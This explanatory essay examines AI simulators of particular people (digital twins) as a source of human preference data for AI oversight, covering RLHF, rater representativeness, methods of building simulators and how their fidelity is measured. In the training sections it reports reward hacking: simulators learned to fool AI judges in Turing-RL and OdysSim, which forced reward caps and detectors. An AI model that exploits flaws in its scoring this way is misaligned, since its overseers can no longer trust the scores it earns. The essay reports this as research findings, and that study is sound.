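# Models of Particular People as a Means of Eliciting Human Preferences for AI Oversight

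## Human feedback, absent people and models of individuals

An individual behavior simulator is an AI model that predicts how a particular real person would answer a question or make a choice. Developers build it from data about that person, such as interviews, survey answers and records of past behavior. Companies usually sell these models as "digital twins", and researchers often call them "generative agents"; "simulator" covers both.

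So far, simulators have been used mainly in social science and market research. They matter to AI oversight because developers rely partly on people's judgments to train and check AI systems, and those judgments are slow to collect and come from few people. A model that predicted a particular person's judgments well could in principle answer for them when they are busy, unreachable or dead. Experiments can measure how accurate the predictions are, but no experiment can settle whether an accurate prediction entitles anyone to act without the person's own answer.

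### How human feedback trains an AI system

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. This makes it fluent, but it also reproduces the patterns in that writing, including harmful ones. Developers then steer it toward answers that people prefer, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the feedback is people's ratings or comparisons of AI outputs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the procedure into four steps. First, human raters, or annotators, rank several outputs by some criterion such as harmfulness. Second, where more than one rater has judged the same output, developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. Third, a second model, called the reward model, learns from the rankings to score any possible output. Fourth, developers adjust the language model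 to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Raters mostly see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. To turn such picks into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of ranking, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

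P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% with no gap, 73% with a gap of one point, and 88% with a gap of two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose that 60 raters out of 100 prefer A and 40 prefer B. The best-fitting gap is about 0.4, which reproduces the 60–40 split. But the reward model keeps no trace of who the 40 were, or of whether the same people also disagreed with the majority on the next question, and the final step pushes the language model toward A for every user. (If developers take a majority vote before they train the reward model, even the split disappears.)

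RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) distinguishes it from a newer kind of training in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a program that verifies the answer to a math problem. Human preferences still matter most where no such check exists, especially for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Some developers also have a language model do part of the rating. This eases the shortage of human raters, but a general-purpose model does not represent anyone in particular.

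### Where human feedback runs short

Good comparison data are expensive and slow to collect, but they can be very effective. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, gives the early example of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger that had not been trained on comparison data. InstructGPT's developers conceded, however, that their raters did not represent the full range of people who would use the models or be affected by them.

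Recruiting more raters does not by itself make them representative. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes an open dataset to which more than 13,000 volunteers contributed in 35 languages. Of these volunteers, 89.1% identified as male, and their median age was 26. Developers also learn little about each rater. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents the Community Alignment dataset, for which the median rater made 67 comparisons. That may be plenty for an average over many raters, but it is little evidence of what one of them would think about an unfamiliar subject.

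Coyne argues that whether an unrepresentative pool of raters is a defect depends on the raters' role. If they merely extend the designers' own judgment to more cases, the designers should pick people who will judge as they would, and may overrule them freely. If the ratings serve as evidence, the raters should be experts for a factual question and something like a poll sample for a question about community standards. The raters must be a random or representative group only if they hold some authority over how the system should behave, and then the designers must also have agreed to be bound by their judgments. Much of the complaint that AI companies consult too few people makes sense only if raters provide evidence or hold authority, and companies seldom state which role they have in mind.

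All this work faces the older problem of preference elicitation, which is how to find out what people want by asking them, watching them choose or having them compare options. These methods can give very different answers. Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*, reports an example from Ned Koh, who co-founded the simulation company Aaru. Ernst & Young surveyed 3,600 people in 30 countries about wealth, and 82% of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Koh puts the share who actually do so at 20% to 30%. He was selling an alternative to surveys, but the gap between intention and behavior is well known to psychologists. A simulator that matched the survey answers perfectly would have been wrong about the behavior, so anyone who builds one has to decide whether it should predict what people say or what they do.

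People may also have no definite preference for a model to predict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' responses often express no real preference, and proposes the consistency of a person's attitude as one way to tell. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values when a choice comes up, and that those preferences shift with context. If they are right, a person has no existing preference about a novel question, so a simulator has to predict how that person would form one.

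The need for judgment grows as AI systems do more. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems when their work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to judge directly. Simulated judgment most obviously helps with the volume of work. If a rater can read fifty answers a day, a simulator of that rater could judge fifty thousand. But if the rater cannot follow a long proof or a large program, a faithful simulator has no obvious way to follow it either.

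### Kinds of absence

An absent stakeholder is someone affected by a decision who takes no part in making it. People are absent for different reasons, which determine what information a simulator could use to model them and who could correct it.

| Who is absent | Example | What a simulator could draw on | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whom nobody asks, though they could answer | Patients at a hospital that adopts an AI system | New interviews, if someone holds them | The person, at once |
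| People who can answer only late | A member of a group that must decide overnight | Earlier interviews and answers | The person, afterwards |
| People who have lost capacity | Someone with advanced dementia | Statements and records from before the loss | Relatives, in part |
| The dead | The author of an ambiguous will | Letters, recordings, records | Those who knew them, in part |
| Those who never could speak for themselves | Newborns, animals | No statements of their own | Nobody |
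| Future people | Someone born in 2100 | Nothing | Nobody yet |

The first group is the largest where AI is concerned. The obvious remedy is to ask them, but that has become difficult. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) estimates that only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Simulators help less than expected because someone who ignores a pollster's text is unlikely to sit through a long interview, so a simulated "hard-to-reach group" will tend to consist of its easier-to-reach members.

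The most favorable case is a person who answers late, because they come back and can correct what was predicted for them. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where an AI agent learns each user's views in an interview and takes part in group deliberations while the user is away. The user can inspect and correct the agent's output at any time. When someone has died or lost capacity, the record of their views stops at some date, and nobody can confirm what they would have said afterwards. The authority a prediction should have depends on the kind of absence, however accurate the prediction is.

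A simulator of a specific person needs data from that person, which rules out the last two groups. A model of a newborn would be a model of what adults think about newborns, and a model of someone born in 2100 would be fiction. Such fiction can still be useful. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested a tool that transcribes a discussion live and adds remarks from invented personas of absent stakeholders. The test took place in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Participants and facilitators said that the tool opened new discussions and raised perspectives they had not considered, but they also found some of the remarks too general and worried about relying on AI for this. Because the personas were invented, none represented a real person who could have objected to its remarks.

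### What sets a simulator apart

The best-known simulators come from Stanford, where researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model imitate each person from the transcript (Stanford HAI, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, 2025). Fidelity is how closely the simulated answers match the ones that the same person gives to the same questions. It makes sense to judge it against how consistently people repeat their own answers.

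Demographic simulation lacks that counterpart. The researcher gives a language model a few attributes and asks it to respond as someone who has them. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man" and warns that such prompts can invite stereotypes. The same simulated person stands in for everyone who fits the description. Aaru's approach is closer to demographic simulation. It assembles thousands of agents into representative populations by age, income, zip code and gender, and also draws on data such as purchase histories. It aims to predict totals, such as the votes in a city election. Roytburg reports that when Aaru tried to predict individuals, including Donald Trump and Jerome Powell, it could not do so accurately even with decades of their public statements.

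A pooled reward model also predicts human judgments, but the score it gives an answer isn't tied to a particular person. The score therefore doesn't show how a particular nurse would rate a chatbot's advice.

Simulated users for software testing are less like simulators of real people than they appear. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a Chinese feature on the simulation industry, describes MatrAIx, a project led from Harvard and MIT with 8.3 billion invented personas. In more than 18,000 tests, AI agents playing some of these personas filled in surveys, chatted with AI systems, browsed websites and used apps. The project's reported success rate of 91.5% measures how often an agent stuck to its assigned character. This is the right measure for finding faults in an app, but it doesn't show whether any living person would behave that way.

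Assistants that book flights or order groceries need some model of their users. Joon Sung Park, chief executive of the simulation company Simile, makes this point in Latent Space's *Simulation* with the example of an assistant that orders Hawaiian pizza for someone who dislikes pineapple. An assistant's user has to live with the results of its actions, whereas a simulator only makes predictions, which have no effect until someone uses them. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, study one such use, in which a language model acts as a person's "digital representative" by taking their place in a group decision and expressing their preferences.

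### Suggesting, adding and replacing

How accurate a simulator has to be depends on how its answers are used. Suppose a developer wants to know how people with chronic illness judge a medical chatbot. Accuracy matters least if simulators of some patients only pick out the chatbot answers most likely to divide opinion, which the developer then shows to real patients. A poor pick wastes a question. Accuracy matters more if real patients rate some of the answers and simulators predict ratings for many more. Prediction errors then affect the result, but the developer can use the real ratings to detect and correct them. Accuracy matters most if the developer uses simulated ratings alone, because a mistake can go unnoticed until the chatbot is in use.

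Researchers and pollsters mostly defend the more limited uses. Anthis and colleagues consider simulations good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, and treat complete studies without human subjects as a later goal. The polling company Gallup has interviewed about 1,000 members of its panel to build simulators. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter see potential in using simulations to refine and pretest questions, but rule out simulated responses in Gallup's published population estimates. YouGov, another pollster, sells twins of its panel members but has real members check the output. Morris and colleagues ran four experiments that copied popular industry methods and concluded that twins could not replace respondents in any way they tried. They published this through a polling firm, which has a stake in that conclusion, while companies that sell twins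 have a stake in the opposite one.

Businesses are buying these models anyway. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers, raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation in July 2026. By then, the pharmacy chain CVS Health had used 400,000 of Simile's twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Aaru, whose clients include McDonald's and Bayer, had raised about $88 million by June 2026, and its last funding round gave it a headline valuation of $1 billion, with less than $10 million in annual recurring revenue, as Roytburg reports. Some customers use the models in the lightest role. On Simile's own site, the head of user research at the finance company Wealthfront says that simulated customers pointed to topics for further research. Simile's broader goal, according to its *Announcing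 our $100M Series A*, is "representation at scale", by which it means that people's voices should be present in decisions about policies as well as products.

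## How a model of one person is built

A simulator combines a language model, which supplies general knowledge of how people think and talk, with a record of one person. Builders can put that record in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, or use it to change the model's parameters, also called weights. They also have to choose which language model to start from, which matters because the training that makes an assistant such as ChatGPT helpful also makes it worse at imitating people in some respects.

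### Self-reports in the prompt

The simplest method requires no training. The builder pastes what a person has said about themselves into the prompt, adds a new question and asks the model to answer as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues did this for the 1,052 Americans of the Stanford study in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2026), using interview transcripts of about 6,500 words, survey answers, or both. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) lists other possible inputs, such as voice files and choices in experimental tasks, and notes that no set of inputs captures a whole person.

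The model's weights don't change. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, given everything in the prompt, and the self-reports shift those probabilities. Park and colleagues identify two ways this happens. The transcript may already contain the answer in a reply to a different question, or the model may have to infer it. A participant who mentions being enrolled in school hasn't said whether they have a supervisor at work, but a full-time student probably has no job and therefore no supervisor.

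Personal data can improve a model's predictions even when they remain poor. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) tested how well models predict a person's ratings of messages. Their accuracy was 24% to 39% without the person's own data and in the low to mid 40s with it.

Even when given a person's record, a model often answers much as it would for anyone. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models' answers to personality questionnaires stayed close to the population average even when the models were given text the person had written. Predictions are also hard to trace to specific parts of the record. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) notes that neither prompting nor fine-tuning specifies how a particular earlier answer shapes a prediction. Someone who objected to their simulator's answer would not know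 which part of their record to correct.

### Fine-tuning on many people's answers

Ordinary training gives a model little practice in judging how much a remark about someone's childhood should count toward their answer about taxes. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialized dataset, can supply that practice. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a plain recipe. Each training example pairs one respondent with one question. The model reads the respondent's profile and the question, and has to produce a single line with the answer that the respondent actually gave. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

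loss = −log P(actual answer | profile, question)

The loss is 0.36 if the model gave the actual answer a probability of 70%, and 2.3 if it gave it only 10%, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. With enough respondents, the model can learn how profiles relate to answers and apply this to someone who was not in the training data.

Builders seldom retrain all the weights. Most of these projects use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each large table of weights W and learns a small correction to it, the product of two narrow tables B and A:

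W_new = W + BA

A 5,000 by 5,000 table contains 25 million numbers. At rank 32, the setting in the recipe above, B and A together contain only 320,000. The result is a small file, called an adapter, that a builder can attach to the original model or remove.

Park and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same model. It matched 69.0% of people's survey answers when it had their interviews and surveys in the prompt, and 75.2% after fine-tuning on other participants' data. When the fine-tuning used demographics alone, accuracy was 62.2%, so most of the benefit depended on rich self-reports. But the training data included other participants' answers to the test questions. A pollster who has asked 800 panel members a question has such data for predicting the answers of 200 more, but there is none for an AI behavior that nobody has yet judged.

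Fine-tuning can also teach the model more about the questions than about the people. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), fine-tuned models captured even less of what set individuals apart than a prompted model did. Training on a narrow task can also damage a model's other abilities, so a simulator that does well on surveys may get worse at other tasks.

A builder can also fine-tune a model on one person's data alone. *Aplaud* (2026) adapts a model separately to each user to predict their answers to new survey questions from their earlier answers in the same survey. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), which simulates people who chat with role-playing AI characters, trains one adapter per user. With fewer than 1,000 examples from each user, retraining all the weights brings a greater risk of overfitting than training an adapter. An overfitted model memorizes a person's past replies and does badly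 on new ones.

### Training replies to pass for the person's own

A survey answer comes from a short list, so a prediction of it is easy to check. In conversation, a person could say many things at the same point, so a simulated reply that differs from the recorded one may still be a good prediction. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces Turing-RL, a method that rewards the model for replies that are hard to tell from the person's own, as in the Turing test, rather than for matching the recorded reply.

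Their data came from people's chats with AI systems and from Reddit discussions, with almost 1,300 users in each set. For each user, they set aside a block of earlier interactions as a history and had a language model summarize it as a short persona. They tested the simulators only on users who had not appeared in training.

Training had two stages. In the first, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote an explanation of what could have led each user to write a given reply, and the simulator learned to produce such an explanation followed by the real reply. In the second, the simulator wrote four candidate replies to the same message. A much larger model acted as judge. It saw the user's history, the real reply and one candidate, in random order, and rated from 1 to 7 which of the two the user had written. A score of 1 meant that the real reply looked much more authentic, and 7 meant that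 the candidate did. The reward for a score s was

reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

Suppose the four candidates score 2, 4, 5 and 7. Their rewards are 0.17, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.67, with an average of 0.50. Training makes replies like the first less likely, leaves those like the second about as likely as before, and encourages those like the last two equally. The reward is capped at a score of 5 because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored.

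For the final test, the researchers recruited 360 people online. Each saw a user's history and two replies, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. The table shows how often they picked the simulated reply.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similarity to the real reply | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

Turing-RL clearly beat the other two on chat. On Reddit it beat only the first-stage model, though people found the Reddit replies harder to judge.

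A perfect simulator would score 50%, so a higher score is not necessarily better. The 57% means that people found the simulated replies slightly more convincing than the real ones. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) criticize tests of this kind in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. They argue that judges who pick the machine's reply as the human one 70% of the time can tell the two apart quite well but are labeling them wrongly. A simulator can win by always giving the most typically human reply, whereas real people vary. Kang and colleagues propose comparing whole sets of real and simulated replies, which would reveal this lack of variety.

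A simulated reply can also pass for a person's without saying what that person would say. When Wang and colleagues gave the simulator only the short persona, without the user's history, its replies passed for the user's about as well with an AI judge, but their content matched the real replies less closely. A simulated reply could have a person's bluntness and spelling but take the opposite side of the argument. This would matter little for testing a chatbot, but a great deal for learning the person's judgment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator could also be used for impersonation.

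### Why a helpful assistant imitates people poorly

GPT-5 and another very large assistant did little better at passing for users than the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. They tended to write long, heavily hedged replies that sounded like an assistant's. Greater general ability did not fix this, because the problem comes from what developers train assistants to do.

A base model is a language model trained to predict human text. Training penalizes it heavily for treating something a person wrote as nearly impossible, so it learns to spread its predictions over the whole range of what people write. Post-training, which includes training on human feedback, then rewards the answers that score best. If 60% of people would answer yes and 40% no, the best prediction is 60–40, but the model gets the most reward by giving the higher-scoring answer every time. Developers limit how far the model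 can drift from its starting point, which slows this narrowing of its answers but does not eliminate it.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, measured the effect on predictions of how groups of people answer. They combined 20 datasets, ranging from moral dilemmas to economic games, and scored each prediction by how much it improved on giving every option the same probability:

score = 100 × (1 − distance from prediction to people / distance from equal split to people)

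If 80% of people would flip a switch to save lives and a model predicts 70%, it is off by 10 points, while a guess of 50% would be off by 30, so the model scores 67. The best model in the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8. It dates from early 2025, and larger models scored higher throughout, so its score is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. On questions where people mostly agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, where 0 means that everyone agrees and 1 means that the answers are evenly spread. For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of roughly 76 to 24. On the most divisive questions, the post-trained models did worse than the base models. The paper also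 separated two effects of post-training: an average gain of 6.5 points, probably from following instructions better, and a loss of 1.7 points from narrower predictions.

Post-training therefore helped on average, but it did harm on the questions where people's answers differ most. SimBench tested groups, so it cannot show how well any model predicts an individual. Still, a model whose range of answers post-training has narrowed gives too little probability to unusual opinions, and the self-reports of someone who holds such opinions have to correct for this.

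One might blame the narrowing on poor training data, since developers often train assistants on text that other models wrote. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, show that it happens even when people wrote all the answers and made all the judgments. The answers that people prefer to receive differ from the ones they would write. Training on preferences aims at this distribution:

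P_preferred(answer) ∝ P_human(answer) × exp(reward / β)

β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point, which here is the real distribution of human answers. Suppose that 70% of people would write a brief answer and 30% a thorough one, and that the exponential term is four times as large for thorough answers. Thorough answers then make up 63% of the target distribution. A reward that favored brief answers would instead make those more common than they are among people. The target matches the human distribution only if every answer gets the same reward.

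Yuan and colleagues trained models on answers that Reddit and StackExchange users had written and voted on. Some training runs weighted all answers equally, while others favored popular or unpopular ones. Models trained with more unequal weights gave less probability to human answers they had not seen, whether the weights favored popular or unpopular answers. Shuffling the weights at random lowered this probability at least as much. Instructing an assistant to play a persona changed its average style but recovered less of the variety among people. Training it directly on human answers worked best.

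This is a strong argument against using an assistant as a simulator without further training, but a weaker one against starting from an assistant and training it further. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, the larger of two models simulated users better when its personal adapter was trained on the assistant version rather than the base version. For the smaller model, the base version did as well or slightly better. The comparison covered only two users.

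### Models trained on human behavior from the start

Kang and colleagues prefer to skip the assistant. They regard a base model as a "persona mixture model", because its training text came from an enormous number of different writers. The probability of the next remark u, given the conversation so far c, is an average over all the speakers z who might be talking:

P(u | c) = Σ P(u | c, z) × P(z | c)

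When a model has little context, many speakers remain possible and its replies vary widely. A few samples of a person's own dialogue rule out most of these speakers, which Kang and colleagues call "binding" the model to that person. An earlier paper, *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026), used long life stories to bind base models to personas, but models had written those stories, so the personas did not represent real people.

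One example shows how the models differ in manner. A simulated traveler had a private list of preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the other speaker began by asking how the traveler was. In the original conversation, the human traveler said they were fine and thanked the speaker, and the base model replied in much the same way. The assistant model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across the travel conversations, assistant models expressed three to seven times as many preferences per remark as base models or people did.

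Base models have faults too. They can wander off the subject, lose track of what the speaker wanted, or produce offensive text. They also know too much to imitate someone who lacks the relevant knowledge. To address the first two problems, Kang and colleagues propose a tandem model, in which a base model writes several candidate remarks and an assistant picks one. The assistant cannot rewrite the remarks, so their wording stays varied. In their tests, tandem models matched the overall range of human remarks about as closely as base models did, and kept more of the usual order of a conversation. But the tests compared collections of remarks, so they do not show whether a few samples of dialogue reveal what a particular person thinks about something they have not mentioned.

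Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODYSSIM*, trained a model, OdysSim, specifically to behave like people. They continued training a base model on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including chats, psychology experiments and role-play. Many of the conversations came without information about the speakers, so a language model wrote a description of the speaker's role, goal and style. It used only the first 60% of the conversation so that the description could not give away the ending. Perplexity on human remarks held back for testing fell from 12.5 to 5.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among.

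The researchers then trained a separate expert for each task with reinforcement learning and merged the experts into one model of 8 billion parameters. The merged model came first or tied for first on 8 of 23 tasks, more than any leading commercial model in the comparison. Reward hacking occurred here too when an AI judge supplied the reward, and the team had to build detectors to limit it.

OdysSim learns to play whomever the prompt describes, which makes it a better starting point for a simulator of a real person. But a language model invented the descriptions for many of its training conversations, and simulating a real person still requires that person's own record.

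### Continual updating and asking when unsure

All these simulators stop learning once they are built. In *Guardian Angels*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2026) proposes one that would keep learning from a single person for as long as they used it. It would emulate its user's values and preferences closely enough to work on their behalf, and would check with them when it was uncertain.

The model would first train on everything available from the user, such as emails, chat logs and notes. It would then update its weights continually as new text arrived, an older technique called dynamic evaluation. Mixing in a little general text would keep it from forgetting its other skills. Several copies of the model would make each prediction separately. If they disagreed, the system would treat the prediction as uncertain and ask the user, a strategy known as active learning. It would then train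 on the answer so that it didn't need to ask the same thing again. Branwen expects well-chosen questions to teach the model far more than passive recording, because daily life is repetitive and seldom shows what someone would think about an unusual case.

The argument for asking draws on a known problem in imitation learning. A model that learns only from a record of someone's behavior is trained only on situations that person encountered. A mistake can put the model in a situation the record doesn't cover, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each of 100 steps and, in the worst case, never recovers from its first mistake. On average, about 37 steps will be wrong. For small error rates, the expected number of errors can grow with the square of the number of steps.

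DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") addresses this by letting the model act and then asking the person what they would have done in the situations it reached, including those it reached by mistake. The model trains on these answers and so learns to recover from its mistakes. If it can keep its error rate at 1% in those situations too, it will make about one error every 100 steps, so its total errors will grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

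That guarantee would not fully apply to Branwen's system, which would ask its user only when it was unsure and so would not ask about mistakes it made confidently. The guarantee also depends on a person who is available, answers consistently, and can step in before an error does lasting harm. The system could suit a busy user who answers the next day, but it could get no more answers after its user died.

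*Guardian Angels* proposes a system that nobody has yet tested, and it reports no results. In the summer of 2026 Branwen was exploring a first prototype, trained on about a gigabyte of Branwen's writing and chat logs, and had founded a startup to pursue the idea. Branwen is an unusually favorable subject, with more than a million logged chat messages available for training. Branwen suggests designing for a cost of over $1,000 a month per user.

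## Measuring a simulator against the person's own consistency

People often answer the same question differently a few weeks apart, so no simulator can be expected to match all their answers. An accuracy of 75% could be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how consistent the people are. A fair test therefore uses the same questions to measure how often the simulator agrees with the person and how often the person agrees with their own earlier answers. Park and colleagues ran the best-known such test. They released their first results in November 2024 and a heavily revised version in November 2026, for which they rebuilt the simulators on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

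### How the study worked

An AI interviewer conducted the two-hour interviews with the 1,052 participants. Its script, taken from the American Voices Project, a large interview study of life in the United States, began with the person's life story and moved on to family, work, health, money and politics. The interviewer added about 80 follow-up questions. Participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five short psychology experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

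The researchers took some care to keep the answers out of the prompts. They dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had asked almost word for word, which left 150. With all 177, the interview-based simulators would have looked three points more accurate. When a prompt contained a person's survey answers, the researchers removed the answer to be predicted but left in closely related ones. For instance, a simulator predicting someone's view of sex before marriage could draw on their view of sex between teenagers. A question about an unfamiliar AI system may not be closely related to anything in anyone's record.

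Park and two co-authors founded Simile after the first analyses, so they had a commercial stake in the field when they revised the paper. They had publicly registered their main hypotheses as data collection began, but later added the most accurate prompted simulator, which combines interview and survey.

Fidelity on the survey means exact agreement with the first round of answers. For each person,

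accuracy = questions on which the simulator gives the person's first answer / all questions

consistency = questions on which the person gives the same answer both times / all questions

Averaging each over all participants gives the first column of this table. The other two columns are ways of scoring the same accuracies.

| What the prediction draws on | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ retest | Share of reachable gap closed |
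|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Interview and survey, fine-tuned open model | 75.2% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 1 |

Demographic simulation was barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. An interview or a set of survey answers added about nine points, and using both added three more. The fine-tuned model did best, helped by other participants' answers.

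An ordinary statistical model provides a more telling comparison. Park and colleagues trained decision trees to predict each survey answer from a person's other answers, using about 840 other participants' answers to that question as examples. The trees reached 72.6%. The combined simulator did as well without being given anyone's answer to the question. When trained on 200 people's answers, the trees reached 69.8%, about the same as the simulator that used the interview alone.

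Better language models have improved accuracy, but may not do so for much longer. In a comparison on 50 participants with a fixed prompt, accuracy from interviews rose by five points between GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Sol, reaching 70%. Claude Opus 5.5 also reached 70% on the same people, and giving it more time to reason made no difference. This match between leading models from rival companies suggests that the transcript now limits accuracy, though 50 people is a small sample. Longer transcripts seem unlikely to help much, since removing 80% of the interview at random lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points.

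### Two scores for the same accuracy

The score that made the study famous is normalized accuracy:

normalized accuracy = accuracy / retest consistency

The combined simulator's normalized accuracy is 72.8 / 79.5, or 0.92. The 2024 version reported 0.85 for GPT-4o simulators built from interviews, the source of the often-quoted claim that AI can copy a person with 85% accuracy. That figure measures accuracy relative to the person's own consistency, not the share of answers that were right. On the 150 questions that the revision scores, the GPT-4o simulators gave the person's answer 65.6% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 0.83.

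Normalized accuracy doesn't show how much of the score is possible without knowing anything about the person. Giving everyone the most common answer scores 0.75, and picking options at random scores 0.44. Only the part of a 0.92 score above 0.75 depends on information about individuals, but readers will naturally compare 0.92 with zero. The revised paper instead reports raw accuracy next to the retest figure and moves the ratios to a supplement.

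The ratio can also be misleading when researchers compute it for each person and then average the results, as the study had planned to do. On the personality test, the combined simulator's scores correlated with people's at 0.86, compared with 0.95 for the retest. Dividing the two gives 0.91, but the average of the individual ratios is 1.00, which would suggest a perfect simulator. A few people whose own two sets of answers barely agreed probably raised the average, because their ratios were very large.

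The alternative is to ask how far the simulator gets from a baseline toward the retest:

gap closed = (accuracy − baseline) / (retest consistency − baseline)

With the most common answer as the baseline, the combined simulator scores (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or about 0.67. Demographic simulation falls from 0.76 on the first score to 0.05. This baseline-adjusted score is better for judging whether a simulator captures a particular person.

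The score depends heavily on the baseline, however. The combined simulator closes 65% of the gap when measured from demographic simulation but 85% when measured from random guessing, so a seller could make the same product look much better by choosing a weaker baseline. The score also counts every miss equally, so choosing "agree" for someone who strongly agrees lowers it as much as choosing "strongly disagree".

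Park and colleagues also checked for individual signal without using the retest. They created a generic respondent by running the same model with no information about anyone. Demographic simulators agreed with this generic respondent 75% of the time, but with the people they represented only 61% of the time. The combined simulators agreed with the generic respondent 64% of the time and with the people they represented 73% of the time. Other studies have found much less individual signal.

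### Is the retest a ceiling?

Both scores treat people's own consistency as the most a simulator could achieve, which is only roughly right. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 90% of the time, depending on their mood. The chance that two of their answers agree is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A simulator that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 1.10. It can score above 1 because mood affects both of the person's answers, and the simulator's prediction is compared with only one of them. On one of the 27 dropped questions, whether the participant's mother had worked for pay, the GPT-4o simulators were right for 97% of people and had a normalized accuracy of 1.05.

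Some participants, on the other hand, probably remembered their first answers and repeated them, which would raise the retest figure. Earlier research had estimated the reliability of 131 of the survey's questions from interviews with the same people two years apart, using a method that separates careless answers from real changes of mind. The two-week consistency was higher than those estimates for 108 of the 131. The true limit on predicting a single answer could therefore be somewhat above or below 79.5%, and small differences in either score near the top of the scale mean little.

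A simulator's score can also depend on which round of answers it is asked to predict. The main results use the first round, in which participants gave the answers to be predicted in the same sitting as the survey answers included in the prompt. Scored against the second round, the combined simulator dropped from 72.8% to 70.7%, while demographic simulation hardly changed. Part of the combined simulator's success apparently came from matching how people answered in that first sitting. Someone who uses a simulator in a person's absence wants to know what the person would say now, so the lower figure is more relevant. The two weeks between rounds are too short to test how well simulators work after people's views change.

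Another problem is that the main results leave out people who did not complete the second round, 406 of the 1,458 whom the recruitment firm invited back. Park and colleagues built simulators for 415 people whom their own records showed as missing that round. The combined version matched 68.3% of these people's first answers, compared with 72.8% for those who returned. Nobody can tell how much of this gap comes from the dropouts being less consistent, because measuring their consistency would require the second-round answers they did not give. Absent stakeholders may well resemble the people who dropped out more than those who came back.

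### Opinions, personality and choices about money

An average over 150 questions mixes facts about people's lives with their opinions, and interviews are much better at revealing the facts. A simulator built from the interview alone matched 80% of answers about facts and behavior but 67% of those about political attitudes and voting. People repeated 85% and 78% of their own answers, respectively. The simulator did worse on the political questions because the transcripts stated or implied the answers to only 26% of them, compared with 70% of the factual questions. Adding survey answers raised accuracy on political attitudes to 71%. Overseeing AI calls for judgments rather than biographical facts, so an interviewer collecting data for it would need to ask about judgments directly.

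The personality questionnaire scores five traits from 1 to 5. The table gives the average error per trait and the correlation between a person's five scores and the simulator's.

| Prediction | Average error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
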